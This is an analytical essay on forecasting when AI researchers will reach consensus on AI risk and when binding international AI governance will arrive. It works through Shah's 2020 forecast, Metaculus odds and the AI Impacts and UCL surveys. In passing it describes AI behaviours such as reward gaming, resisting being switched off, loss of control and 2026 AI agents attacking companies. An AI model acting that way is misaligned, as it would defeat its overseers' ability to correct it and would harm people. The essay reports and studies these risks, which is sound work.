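# Forecasting when AI researchers will agree about AI risk and when binding global AI governance will arrive

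## What is being forecast, and why do people want the dates?

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are about when a system will pass some test or will match people across most intellectual work, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A smaller group is about what people will believe or decide, in particular when machine learning researchers will agree about the risks of advanced AI and when states will adopt binding international rules for it. These two events are social milestones, while technical milestones depend on what an AI system can do on a stated test. People who plan for advanced AI want dates for the social milestones because many of their plans need one or the other to happen first. For example, a plan to limit dangerous systems by treaty is of little use if the treaty comes ten years after the systems.

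Neither event has an agreed definition. Proposals for global governance, for example, differ in what they cover and whether they would bind states. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety held by the United Nations and Barbados in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The summit aimed only at common principles and methods that each state could fit to its own system, not at a treaty or binding rules, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026). Two months earlier, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York had called for negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons to begin that November, as the Future of Life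 Institute, a co-sponsor, reported in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed a treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict research and set up an international body to monitor AI development.

The forecast depends largely on which of these definitions is used. In October 2025, users of Metaculus, a website that pools the estimates of volunteer forecasters, gave a 40% chance that a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members would exist before 2029. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, though only 22 people had answered, so this estimate is less reliable. Agreement among researchers is even less clearly defined, since nobody has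 settled which researchers count, what they would have to agree on, or how many would have to agree.

### Dates, odds and "never"

A forecast of when something will happen should be a probability distribution over dates, with probabilities for each period and for "never" that add up to 100%. At one point, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 1% chance by 2025, 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. These figures are cumulative, so 19 points fall between 2025 and 2030 and ten in the next five years. The other 63% covers everything after 2040, including "never". The forecast therefore has no median date, a year with even odds on either side, before 2040, and it may not have one at all.

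Leaving out "never" can make an event sound much closer than the forecasters believe it to be. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, as it reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked its standing panel of AI experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability that one would occur by the end of 2050. On the assumption that it does occur, the experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. It would be easy to repeat this as "experts expect a major AI disaster by 2035". But half of 62% is 31%, so the panel thought such a disaster by 2035 a good deal less likely than not. (Medians don't multiply exactly; the point survives the rounding.)

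Forecasters also write rules in advance, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether the event has happened. The same panel estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the developer Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling is correct on the wording, but it would baffle someone who had read only the headlines.

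Changing one verb can make as much difference to a forecast. When Metaculus asked whether the two powers would have signed such a treaty, the forecast for 2030 was 35%, compared with 20% when it asked whether they would be "party to" one. Signing comes before a treaty binds anyone, though part of the gap may be due to the two questions having different small groups of forecasters. For questions that no public record could settle, such as what researchers privately think, the *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a panel that judges whether the event has occurred. This makes more questions answerable, but forecasters must then predict the panel's judgement as well as the event itself.

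Forecasters usually base a starting estimate on the past. They pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one, and take from it a base rate, which is how often or how fast the event happened in those cases. The estimate therefore depends on which cases they pick. Scher uses historical arms control agreements, while a forecaster who thinks of AI as a consumer product or an ordinary export will choose other cases and start from a different number. In an extreme example, *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes the base rate for human extinction as zero and argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start there. The essay concedes that this is only mild comfort. I think it is hardly any comfort, because no one could have survived a human extinction to record it.

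### Consensus and convergence

Forecasters of expert opinion need to distinguish consensus from convergence. Consensus here means that a stated share of a stated population accepts a stated claim. Convergence means that the spread of opinion narrows over time, whichever way the average moves.

Suppose five researchers each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. At first they answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8%. Five years later the same people answer 2, 5, 15, 40 and 70%. The median has tripled from 5% to 15%, so a newspaper could fairly report that experts have grown more worried. But they also agree less, because the gap between the lowest and highest answers has grown from 6 percentage points to 68. Whether they have reached a new consensus depends on what share of the group must agree. All five first put the risk below 10%, and three of the five now put it at 10% or more,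 which is a consensus if the threshold is one half but not if it is two thirds.

Experts on real panels do disagree this widely, and the median alone doesn't show it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

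The population matters at least as much as the threshold. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard University asked their audience a nearly identical question beforehand, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). "Most respondents see a serious risk" would therefore be true of the audience but false of the researchers. The paper lists the audience's self-selection among the likely causes of the gap, along with small differences in wording and the two years between the surveys.

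Authors often use the word "consensus" less carefully. *New Survey*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reported "broad expert consensus" based on replies from 51 of 92 invited specialists, who rated statements about what AGI laboratories should do. The replies are good evidence of what those specialists want from laboratories, but they can't show what the ordinary machine learning researcher thinks or how large anyone believes the danger to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concerns what to study, and people can agree on that while disagreeing entirely about what the research will find.

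### Which risk?

"AI risk" covers several kinds of danger. The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review commissioned by governments, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, which the *Singapore Consensus* defines as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks include damage to the labour market and to human autonomy. People who fear extinction may see several of these dangers as possible causes. The usual term, existential risk from AI, covers both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

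Someone can accept one claim about AI risk and reject the others. The experts who gave a 62% chance to a harmful event by 2050 gave much lower chances to AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A headline writer could use the first figure to claim that "experts agree that AI is dangerous" or the others to claim that "experts dismiss AI catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them, only about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random.

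The division matters in practice. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities observed that the public might fear unreliable AI in nuclear weapons systems without worrying about an AGI with the wrong goals. The measures that the first fear makes possible would not necessarily help with the second. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, could enter into force without addressing loss of control.

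### Does anything depend on the experts agreeing?

In 2020 Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, set out to forecast the year in which half of the leading researchers concerned with AGI would share the main safety worries. He thought the date mattered because researchers influence whether companies and governments act on a risk. In any realistic plan where developers knowingly deal with a risk before deploying a system, they have to spend more money or time or accept worse performance, which people in the field call the alignment tax. A company's decision-makers will accept this only if they think it necessary, and their senior researchers shape what they think. A government will regulate only if someone persuades it that the risk is real, and it will probably defer to prestigious AI experts. Shah assumed that the risk was real. He also allowed that agreement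 among AGI researchers might be enough, because a company that knows it can build AGI will ignore people who say it can't be done.

The premise about companies is partly right. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model for a time without waiting for the whole field to agree. That fits Shah's narrower version, in which the people who matter are the company's own. But company leaders disagree, and even those who are convinced may not act. Mediafax reported that by the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. A chief executive may therefore believe the warning and still conclude that stopping alone would achieve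 nothing. Companies also don't have to be convinced, because a state can compel them to act.

Governments seek expert advice on AI, but that doesn't mean they defer to it. The nations at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the International AI Safety Report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*, so even a minister who wanted to do whatever the experts said would find no instructions in it. Its contributors also judged the evidence still insufficient to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of present systems would lead to loss of control.

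On the rival view, governments act mostly for their own reasons. Washington issued its directive of June 2026 while researchers still disagreed. In September, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that rests mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), while several of the field's best-known figures were asking for a slowdown. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Raising concerns in a speech commits a leader to little, but nothing suggests that these leaders were waiting for a majority of machine learning researchers to agree before they spoke.

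Guest allows for this possibility by defining a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern about extreme AI risk among the relevant audiences makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. The audience might be a few officials or the general public, and a visible accident or a film might alarm them. He gives American counter-terrorism law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example from another field, but warns that he had not checked his historical cases. He also explains why even a frightened government may do nothing. It may be unable to put adequate measures in place in time, decide that the benefits of AI justify the danger, or fail to reach an agreement, as when the United States and China each expect the other to cheat on limits to training.

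Shah's argument is most persuasive when a risk has caused no casualties and only specialists can assess it, as is roughly true of loss of control. Politicians then depend mostly on what researchers tell them, and disagreement among researchers gives them an excuse to wait. The argument is much weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, where governments have their own experts and motives. Governments could therefore sign a treaty on autonomous weapons while researchers still disagree about extinction. Even if researchers came to agree about extinction, a treaty that deals with it could still be decades away.

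## When could we say that AI researchers agree about the risk?

Rohin Shah's 2020 forecast is useful because he wrote down exactly what would count as agreement. Ought's *Competition* (2020) gives his definition, his first forecast and the reasons for it. Ought, a research organisation studying how people might delegate their reasoning, then offered prizes to strangers who could change his mind or predict how he would change it.

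### Shah's definition

Shah imagined talking to every top AI researcher once a year. He counted as "top" the 1,000 highest-paid researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He would not teach them anything about safety, only find out what they already believed. After each conversation he would answer three yes-or-no questions:

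1. Is this person's work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one concern is still unsolved, and that we should not build superintelligent AGI until we solve it?

Consensus arrives in the first year when at least half of the people whose work relates to AGI get a yes on all three.

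For the question about understanding, Shah would have looked in 2020 for a grasp of three ideas. Reward gaming is when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to work out what people want. Shah would not have asked about inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers trained it for, because safety researchers did not yet agree on its importance. The standard therefore depends on what safety researchers think that year, so someone with the same knowledge could pass in 2020 and fail in 2026.

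One commenter pointed out that the question about waiting doesn't define "build superintelligent AGI". If it includes basic theory that somebody might use later, almost no one will agree to wait, because anyone doing such work would be admitting to acting irresponsibly. If it means only the final phase of training a working system, the commenter hoped that well over half would already agree. Shah replied that he meant the final phase, which makes his threshold for agreement easier to meet than it first appears. It also lets researchers agree to wait without changing their current work, which is hardly ever the final phase.

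A researcher can also count as a "no" because they have never heard of reward gaming, or because they understand all the concerns and think somebody has solved them. If safety research went very well, the share of researchers who count as a "yes" might never reach one half. Shah's rules put that outcome under "after 2100", along with the outcome in which AI kills everyone before the researchers agree.

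### How the denominator decides the answer

Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 top researchers do work related to AGI. Of these, 700 understand the safety concerns, and 400 of the 700 agree that superintelligent AGI should wait. Whether "most researchers agree" then depends on which group we count, because 400 is a majority of the 700 but not of the 1,200 or the 2,000.

| Agreement as a share of | Calculation | Result |
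|---|---|---|
| All top researchers | 400 ÷ 2,000 | 20% |
| Those whose work relates to AGI (Shah's rule) | 400 ÷ 1,200 | 33% |
| Those who also understand the concerns | 400 ÷ 700 | 57% |

There is no consensus on Shah's rule, though campaigners could truthfully say that most AGI researchers who understand the concerns share them, and sceptics that four in five leading AI researchers do not. To reach one half on Shah's rule, 600 people would have to pass, which is 86% of everyone who understands the concerns. If nobody new learned about the concerns, safety advocates would have to persuade over two thirds of the 300 who have heard the case and rejected it.

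One entrant in the contest made this mistake at first. The entrant went through Google Scholar's 20 most-cited AI researchers and guessed that about nine qualified and that seven of those nine (78%) would agree to wait. The entrant gave a 65% chance that Shah's threshold would be met within a couple of years, but then noticed that Shah's denominator also included people who did not understand the concerns. The entrant lowered the estimate of the current share to between a quarter and a third, after also allowing for famous researchers being more likely to have read about safety, since people keep asking them about it, and for people in industry being less concerned.

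Counting only informed researchers also selects a group more sympathetic to the arguments for risk. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of interviews with AI researchers, found that those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to be sympathetic. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people inclined to worry may seek them out. In the first case, but not the second, the 57% is a fair estimate of what the whole field would think after reading the arguments.

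The answer also depends on whose work counts as "related to AGI". Ethan Perez, who won one of the contest's prizes, observed that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, tended to accept the safety concerns, while those working on language mostly did not understand them. He looked through the 100 most-cited language researchers and recognised one who would probably be sympathetic, and found about the same in computer vision. Perez also expected much of the progress towards AGI to come from these less receptive fields, and Shah confirmed that he took a broad view of what was related. Perez was right about language. In 2020 a forecaster could still have excluded most language researchers, but after several years of large language models nobody could sensibly do so now.

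The share can rise without anyone changing their mind. Work on AGI safety counts as related to AGI, so a company that hires well-paid safety researchers raises the share. If 100 of them replaced 100 unpersuaded colleagues among the 1,200 in the example, the share would go from 33% to 42%. Another entrant thought younger researchers were more likely to be concerned about safety, which would also raise the share as they replaced older ones. Shah said he hadn't considered this.

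### Shah's first forecast, step by step

Shah spent about half an hour on his prior, meaning his forecast before he read anyone else's evidence. He first put the chance that a majority already agreed at 0.1%. He later called this "way too confident" and said he had meant to write 1%.

He expected researchers to change their minds after a warning shot, an AI failure alarming enough to draw attention to the danger, or after an excellent paper or a series of such things. Influential researchers would take notice first, and concern would spread through the rest of the field over the next one to ten years. His evidence that ideas can spread this fast was the influence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, and the speed with which fairness and bias had become mainstream topics. He admitted that he would like more examples. Neither example required researchers to say that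 the field should hold off from building something, so they may well make the process look quicker than it would be.

Shah based his date for consensus on a forecast about technology. His median for AI reaching roughly human-level reasoning was 20 years away, around 2040. He expected warning shots a few years before that, and then one to ten years for concern to spread. For example, a warning shot in 2036 followed by five years of spread gives 2041. His median for consensus was therefore also about 20 years away, assuming consensus comes at all.

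He next estimated the chance that agreement would never come. He gave 10% to no significant warning shot occurring before superintelligent AI, either because progress is too sudden or because safety methods work well on early systems and then stop working. He gave another 15% to researchers failing to respond, because too few of them change their minds, the change takes too long, or this particular group ignores the subject. That makes 25% for "never". He added about 10% for AGI or the warning shots coming only after 2100, or for the safety community disappearing before then. In total, he gave 35% to "after 2100 or never".

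He gave a 75% chance that consensus comes at some point and put half of that probability in the first 20 years. This gives 37.5%, which he rounded to about 35%. That left 30% for the years between 2040 and 2100. He then adjusted a curve in Elicit, Ought's forecasting tool, until it fitted these figures and looked roughly lognormal, with an early peak and a long right tail.

When "never" is included, his forecast reaches a cumulative probability of 50% only between 2040 and 2100. If the 30% were spread evenly over those years, it would reach 50% in 2070, but with his curve it would do so somewhat earlier.

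The forecast therefore depends mostly on the date of human-level AI. A reader who accepts every other step but expects human-level reasoning in 2030 should also expect consensus around 2030, if it comes. This is strange, because people would then have ten fewer years to talk, publish and retire.

### What the comments changed

Most of the commenters thought Shah was too pessimistic about the near future. One argued that a clear majority of AGI researchers must already know about reward gaming, and that outsiders tend to underestimate how much these researchers understand. The commenter also thought the researchers would readily agree to fix the problems first, because they believed AGI was far enough off that somebody would fix them anyway. Shah answered that he required an understanding of all three ideas, and he changed his forecast only slightly. He agreed that a lack of understanding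 was a bigger obstacle than an unwillingness to wait.

An employee of Ought guessed that 30 minutes of reading could teach a researcher enough to pass. Shah thought an hour might be enough. But the researcher would first have to want to learn, and then find the right sources among a thousand blog posts with little guidance on which ones matter. Shah took these two obstacles as strong evidence that most researchers had not done the reading.

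Another commenter cited a 2017 review of 45 AGI projects, in which 12 were actively working on safety, three acknowledged the issue, two dismissed it and 28 had no stated position. Shah didn't think this sort of evidence answered his question. He wrote that many people believe we should be careful with any hugely important technology, so they will say safety matters without much idea of why AGI in particular might be dangerous. He was right, and his objection also applies to many of the statements and surveys people have cited since.

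One entrant suggested replacing the story about warning shots with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened yet. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the rule gives a probability of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) that it will occur in the next *m* years. The entrant counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference founded the field of AI. That was 64 years before 2020, so the chance of consensus within 20 more years is 20 ÷ 85, or about 24%. Shah replied that one could as well start in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made what he saw as the first real attempt to bring the concerns to AI researchers. Then *n* is six and the formula gives 20 ÷ 27, or 74%. Shah's own estimate of 35% lies between the two. The rule's result depends almost entirely on the starting year, which is a matter of judgment.

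Another commenter questioned whether researchers would reason their way to agreement. The commenter compared opinion in a close-knit field to the office closures of early 2020, when evidence about Covid had been available for some time before everyone acted at once, partly from fear and partly because nobody wanted to be the last to take it seriously. On this view, consensus could come sooner and more suddenly than Shah's forecast implied. Shah said he had already assumed something similar, and that he also imagined compelling demonstrations persuading researchers, whether or not those demonstrations had much to do with the real reasons for worry. If consensus forms this way, many researchers might say they are concerned but still fail his test of understanding.

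The most pessimistic comment came from an Ought employee who thought it 60% likely that the threshold would not be met by 2100, mainly because they saw a 50% chance that a global catastrophe would end the discussion first. Shah put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%, but he still moved some probability to the far end of his forecast.

His revised forecast gave a 3% chance that a majority already agreed, up from 0.1%, and a 40% chance that agreement would come "after 2100 or never", up from 35%. Ought described this as a bit more optimistic and more uncertain. It is more uncertain, but the chance of consensus by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%, so the optimism can only be about how soon agreement might come.

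Ought scored each entry by its distance from Shah's revised curve, measured by KL divergence. Perez won with an entry that moved Shah's dates earlier, although he believed they should move about five years later. He had noticed that the other commenters were more hopeful than Shah, and predicted that Shah would follow them. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022, made small changes elsewhere and cut the probability of "after 2100 or never" by a tenth. Shah raised that last probability, but the other entrants had cut it by more than Perez had.

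The contest is therefore poor evidence about AI researchers. It paid people to predict Shah's forecast, and at least one entrant said the submitted curve was an attempt to win, not a personal forecast or a best guess about Shah's. Some people also stated their own views. One put the chance that a majority already agreed at 10%, and the Ought employee who was so pessimistic about 2100 put it at 25%, against Shah's 3%. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about a factor of eight, even though all three people were using the same definition in the same month. Since they disagreed about what researchers already believed, resolving the disagreement requires interviewing researchers rather than forecasting.

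### The same event by 2030

*AGI Predictions* (2020), a November post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers whether more than half of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030. It borrowed Shah's conditions about understanding and waiting. Readers marked their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the estimates were low. One respondent objected that, from their own research, AGI researchers mostly agreed already but described the problem differently and cared about different time frames. Another replied that the definition was stronger than it appeared, and that this explained the low estimates.

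Both could easily be right. A researcher who worries that AI systems will behave unreliably in hospitals over the next five years, and who calls this "robustness", is concerned about safety in any ordinary sense. But unless they also understand instrumental convergence and want superintelligent AGI delayed, they count against the majority.

The poll deserves less weight than Shah's forecast. Readers could see how others had voted before voting themselves, as one of them complained, so the answers were not independent. The post linked to Shah's definition but did not repeat his list of 2,000 people, so each reader could picture a different population. Several readers who explained their votes on other questions put the chance of AGI causing an existential catastrophe at 40% or more, so they were guessing at the opinions of people much less worried than they were. In 2030, no one will be able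 to tell who was right unless somebody has conducted interviews like Shah's.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Shah's definition of agreement is one of several in use, and some of the others have arguably been met.

The loosest standard for agreement is that most researchers endorse a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several of the most famous people in the field signed it. Their signatures show that the concern is respectable, but the list can't show that most researchers share it, because those who did not sign may have disagreed or may never have heard of the statement.

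Whether a survey shows agreement depends on how strong a claim it asks researchers to endorse. A commenter in Ought's contest quoted a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Asked about an argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, 70% said that it pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance, 39% said the problem was at least important, and 8.4% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in the field. If consensus means agreement among half of those who answer such a survey, researchers agreed about a decade ago that the problem was at least moderately important, but they were nowhere near agreeing that it should come first.

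A second approach is to ask researchers for a probability and see whether the median reaches a chosen threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, not all of whom were counted in the answers on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer to that question was 5%, meaning that at least half of those who answered it gave 5% or more. That would count as consensus if the threshold were 5%, but not if it were 10%. The choice between them is arbitrary, and people tend to pick a threshold after seeing the results.

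This approach also measures something different from Shah's. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 2% might still want superintelligent AGI to wait because they consider that risk unacceptable. Another who puts it at 20% might want to continue because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, or because AI might prevent other disasters. The median risk estimate could therefore double while Shah's share stayed the same.

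Some people would accept convergence, a narrowing spread of opinion, as agreement. Showing it requires asking comparable groups the same question at least twice. The result can also depend on whether the spread is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose that the middle half of researchers first give answers between 1% and 10%, and later between 20% and 40%. The spread has widened from nine percentage points to 20, but the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom has fallen from ten to two. For small probabilities the ratio is usually the better guide, since 1% and 10% would justify very different precautions. Opinion could also converge on the view that the risk is negligible, so a narrowing spread wouldn't by itself mean that researchers were calling for action.

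The strictest definitions require agreement on what to do. The specialists GovAI surveyed did agree on many practices for AGI laboratories, so this kind of consensus already exists, though only within one invited group and on mostly modest measures. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a question on a small prediction market, sets a much stricter test. It is about whether leading researchers will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The market's creator intends to look for agreement among at least 90% of leading AI developers, as well as leading AI systems, and to have three leading AI systems judge the evidence a year after AGI arrives. Traders gave this a 35% chance, assuming AGI arrives by 2050, since the market is void otherwise. That is surprisingly high for a 90% threshold, and it deserves little weight because so little money is at stake.

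Shah's question falls between these extremes because it requires both a belief about danger and a view about what follows from it. The best evidence on whether researchers had met its criteria is about their understanding. Vael Gates, who interviewed dozens of machine learning researchers in 2022, reported in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of them had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. Nearly all of them had papers at the two main conferences, which makes them a much broader group than Shah's top 2,000, and someone can understand reward gaming without knowing the word "alignment". Still, if most had not heard of the field by name, it is unlikely that half could have explained its three main concerns.

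Far more researchers must now have heard the arguments than in 2022. That makes the understanding condition easier to meet, but it is little evidence of how many would agree to wait. If the 2026 incidents involving runaway AI agents are the warning shot that Shah expected, his estimate that agreement would take one to ten years to spread would put a majority between 2027 and 2036. He put a 15% chance on researchers seeing the warning and not responding.

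## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and how much depends on the survey?

Shah imagined interviewing 2,000 leading researchers every year, but forecasters have only a handful of email surveys. Most of the figures that newspapers quote come from one series, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. The latest results in the series appeared in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the researchers answered in December 2024.

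### Four waves of one survey

The 2016 and 2022 waves went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues widened the 2023 wave to six venues, and the fourth wave used the same six. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the fourth wave, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

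| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence is AI Impacts' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can.

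The risk column covers answers to different questions. Every respondent divides 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. This question dates from 2016. By 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The second adds "within the next 100 years". The third asks about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI.

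On the general question, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high answers. For example, if five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, their median would be 10% and their mean about 19%, close to the 2024 results.

The survey question covers both human extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment, but people often report the median answer as the chance of extinction alone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Headline writers made the same mistake with the 5% figure in January 2024, according to Scientific American's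 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who expects machines to take permanent control but leave everyone alive and comfortable could answer 90%.

### Has opinion converged?

Opinion has shifted, but probably by less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. Suppose that 52 out of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and 48 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If three of the 52 change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, even though the other 97 have not changed their answers. Something like this may well have happened. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three direct questions. The mean, which rose by two points, is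 a better measure of how far opinion shifted.

Convergence would require the spread of answers to narrow, and there is no good evidence that it has. In 2024 about half of the researchers answered below 10%, while 26% answered 25% or more. The gap between the mean and the median shrank from 11 points to eight, so the distribution may have become less lopsided, but so many answers are round numbers that a few people moving from 5% to 10% would produce most of that change.

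Respondents split almost evenly on what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reported that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" grew from 5% to 9% between 2023 and 2024. Individual researchers are often uncertain too. AI Impacts found that in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

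Researchers do agree on some weaker claims. In the fourth wave, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, which passes a two-thirds threshold among those who answered. But saying so commits a researcher to very little, and some respondents would presumably receive some of the extra funding. None of the questions described here covers whether superintelligent AGI should wait, as Shah's test did. Answers about the pace of AI over the next five years don't show this, because a respondent could choose "faster" and still want the final training run to wait, or choose "slower" only out of worry about jobs.

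The fourth wave also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews conducted an online survey of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In total, more than half favoured some kind of slowdown, compared with about a third in December 2024.

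This difference could come from the incidents or from how the surveys were run. It is too large to be chance alone, since a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points. But the two surveys recruited differently and offered different options, and Cybernews asked its questions a few weeks after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger. People who were alarmed that month had more reason to respond. The shift could still be real, but a fifth AI Impacts wave would be much better evidence of it.

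### How can 3% and 10% both be right?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by a team at University College London, seems to flatly contradict the AI Impacts results. In its survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, within six months of the fourth AI Impacts wave, so a change of mood between the two surveys probably explains little of the difference.

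The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. Coders sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some into two or three. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

With so many categories, any single one was bound to be small. Two others, alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), also overlap with what AI Impacts asks about. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since the coders may have counted some answers twice. But O'Donovan and colleagues also grouped the worries about how people use AI, and these came to nearly 25%. Existential risk is therefore a minority worry however one draws the categories, though the 3% figure understates how common it is.

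The more important difference is that AI Impacts asks how likely a catastrophe is, while the London team asked what worries people most. A researcher who is certain that AI is spreading false information now could reasonably write "misinformation" in reply to the London team and still put 10% on disempowerment at some point in the future.

AI Impacts' respondents rank their worries in much the same order. In the fourth wave, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Cybernews poll, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, but respondents most often chose malicious use (37.9%) as the main danger of the next ten years.

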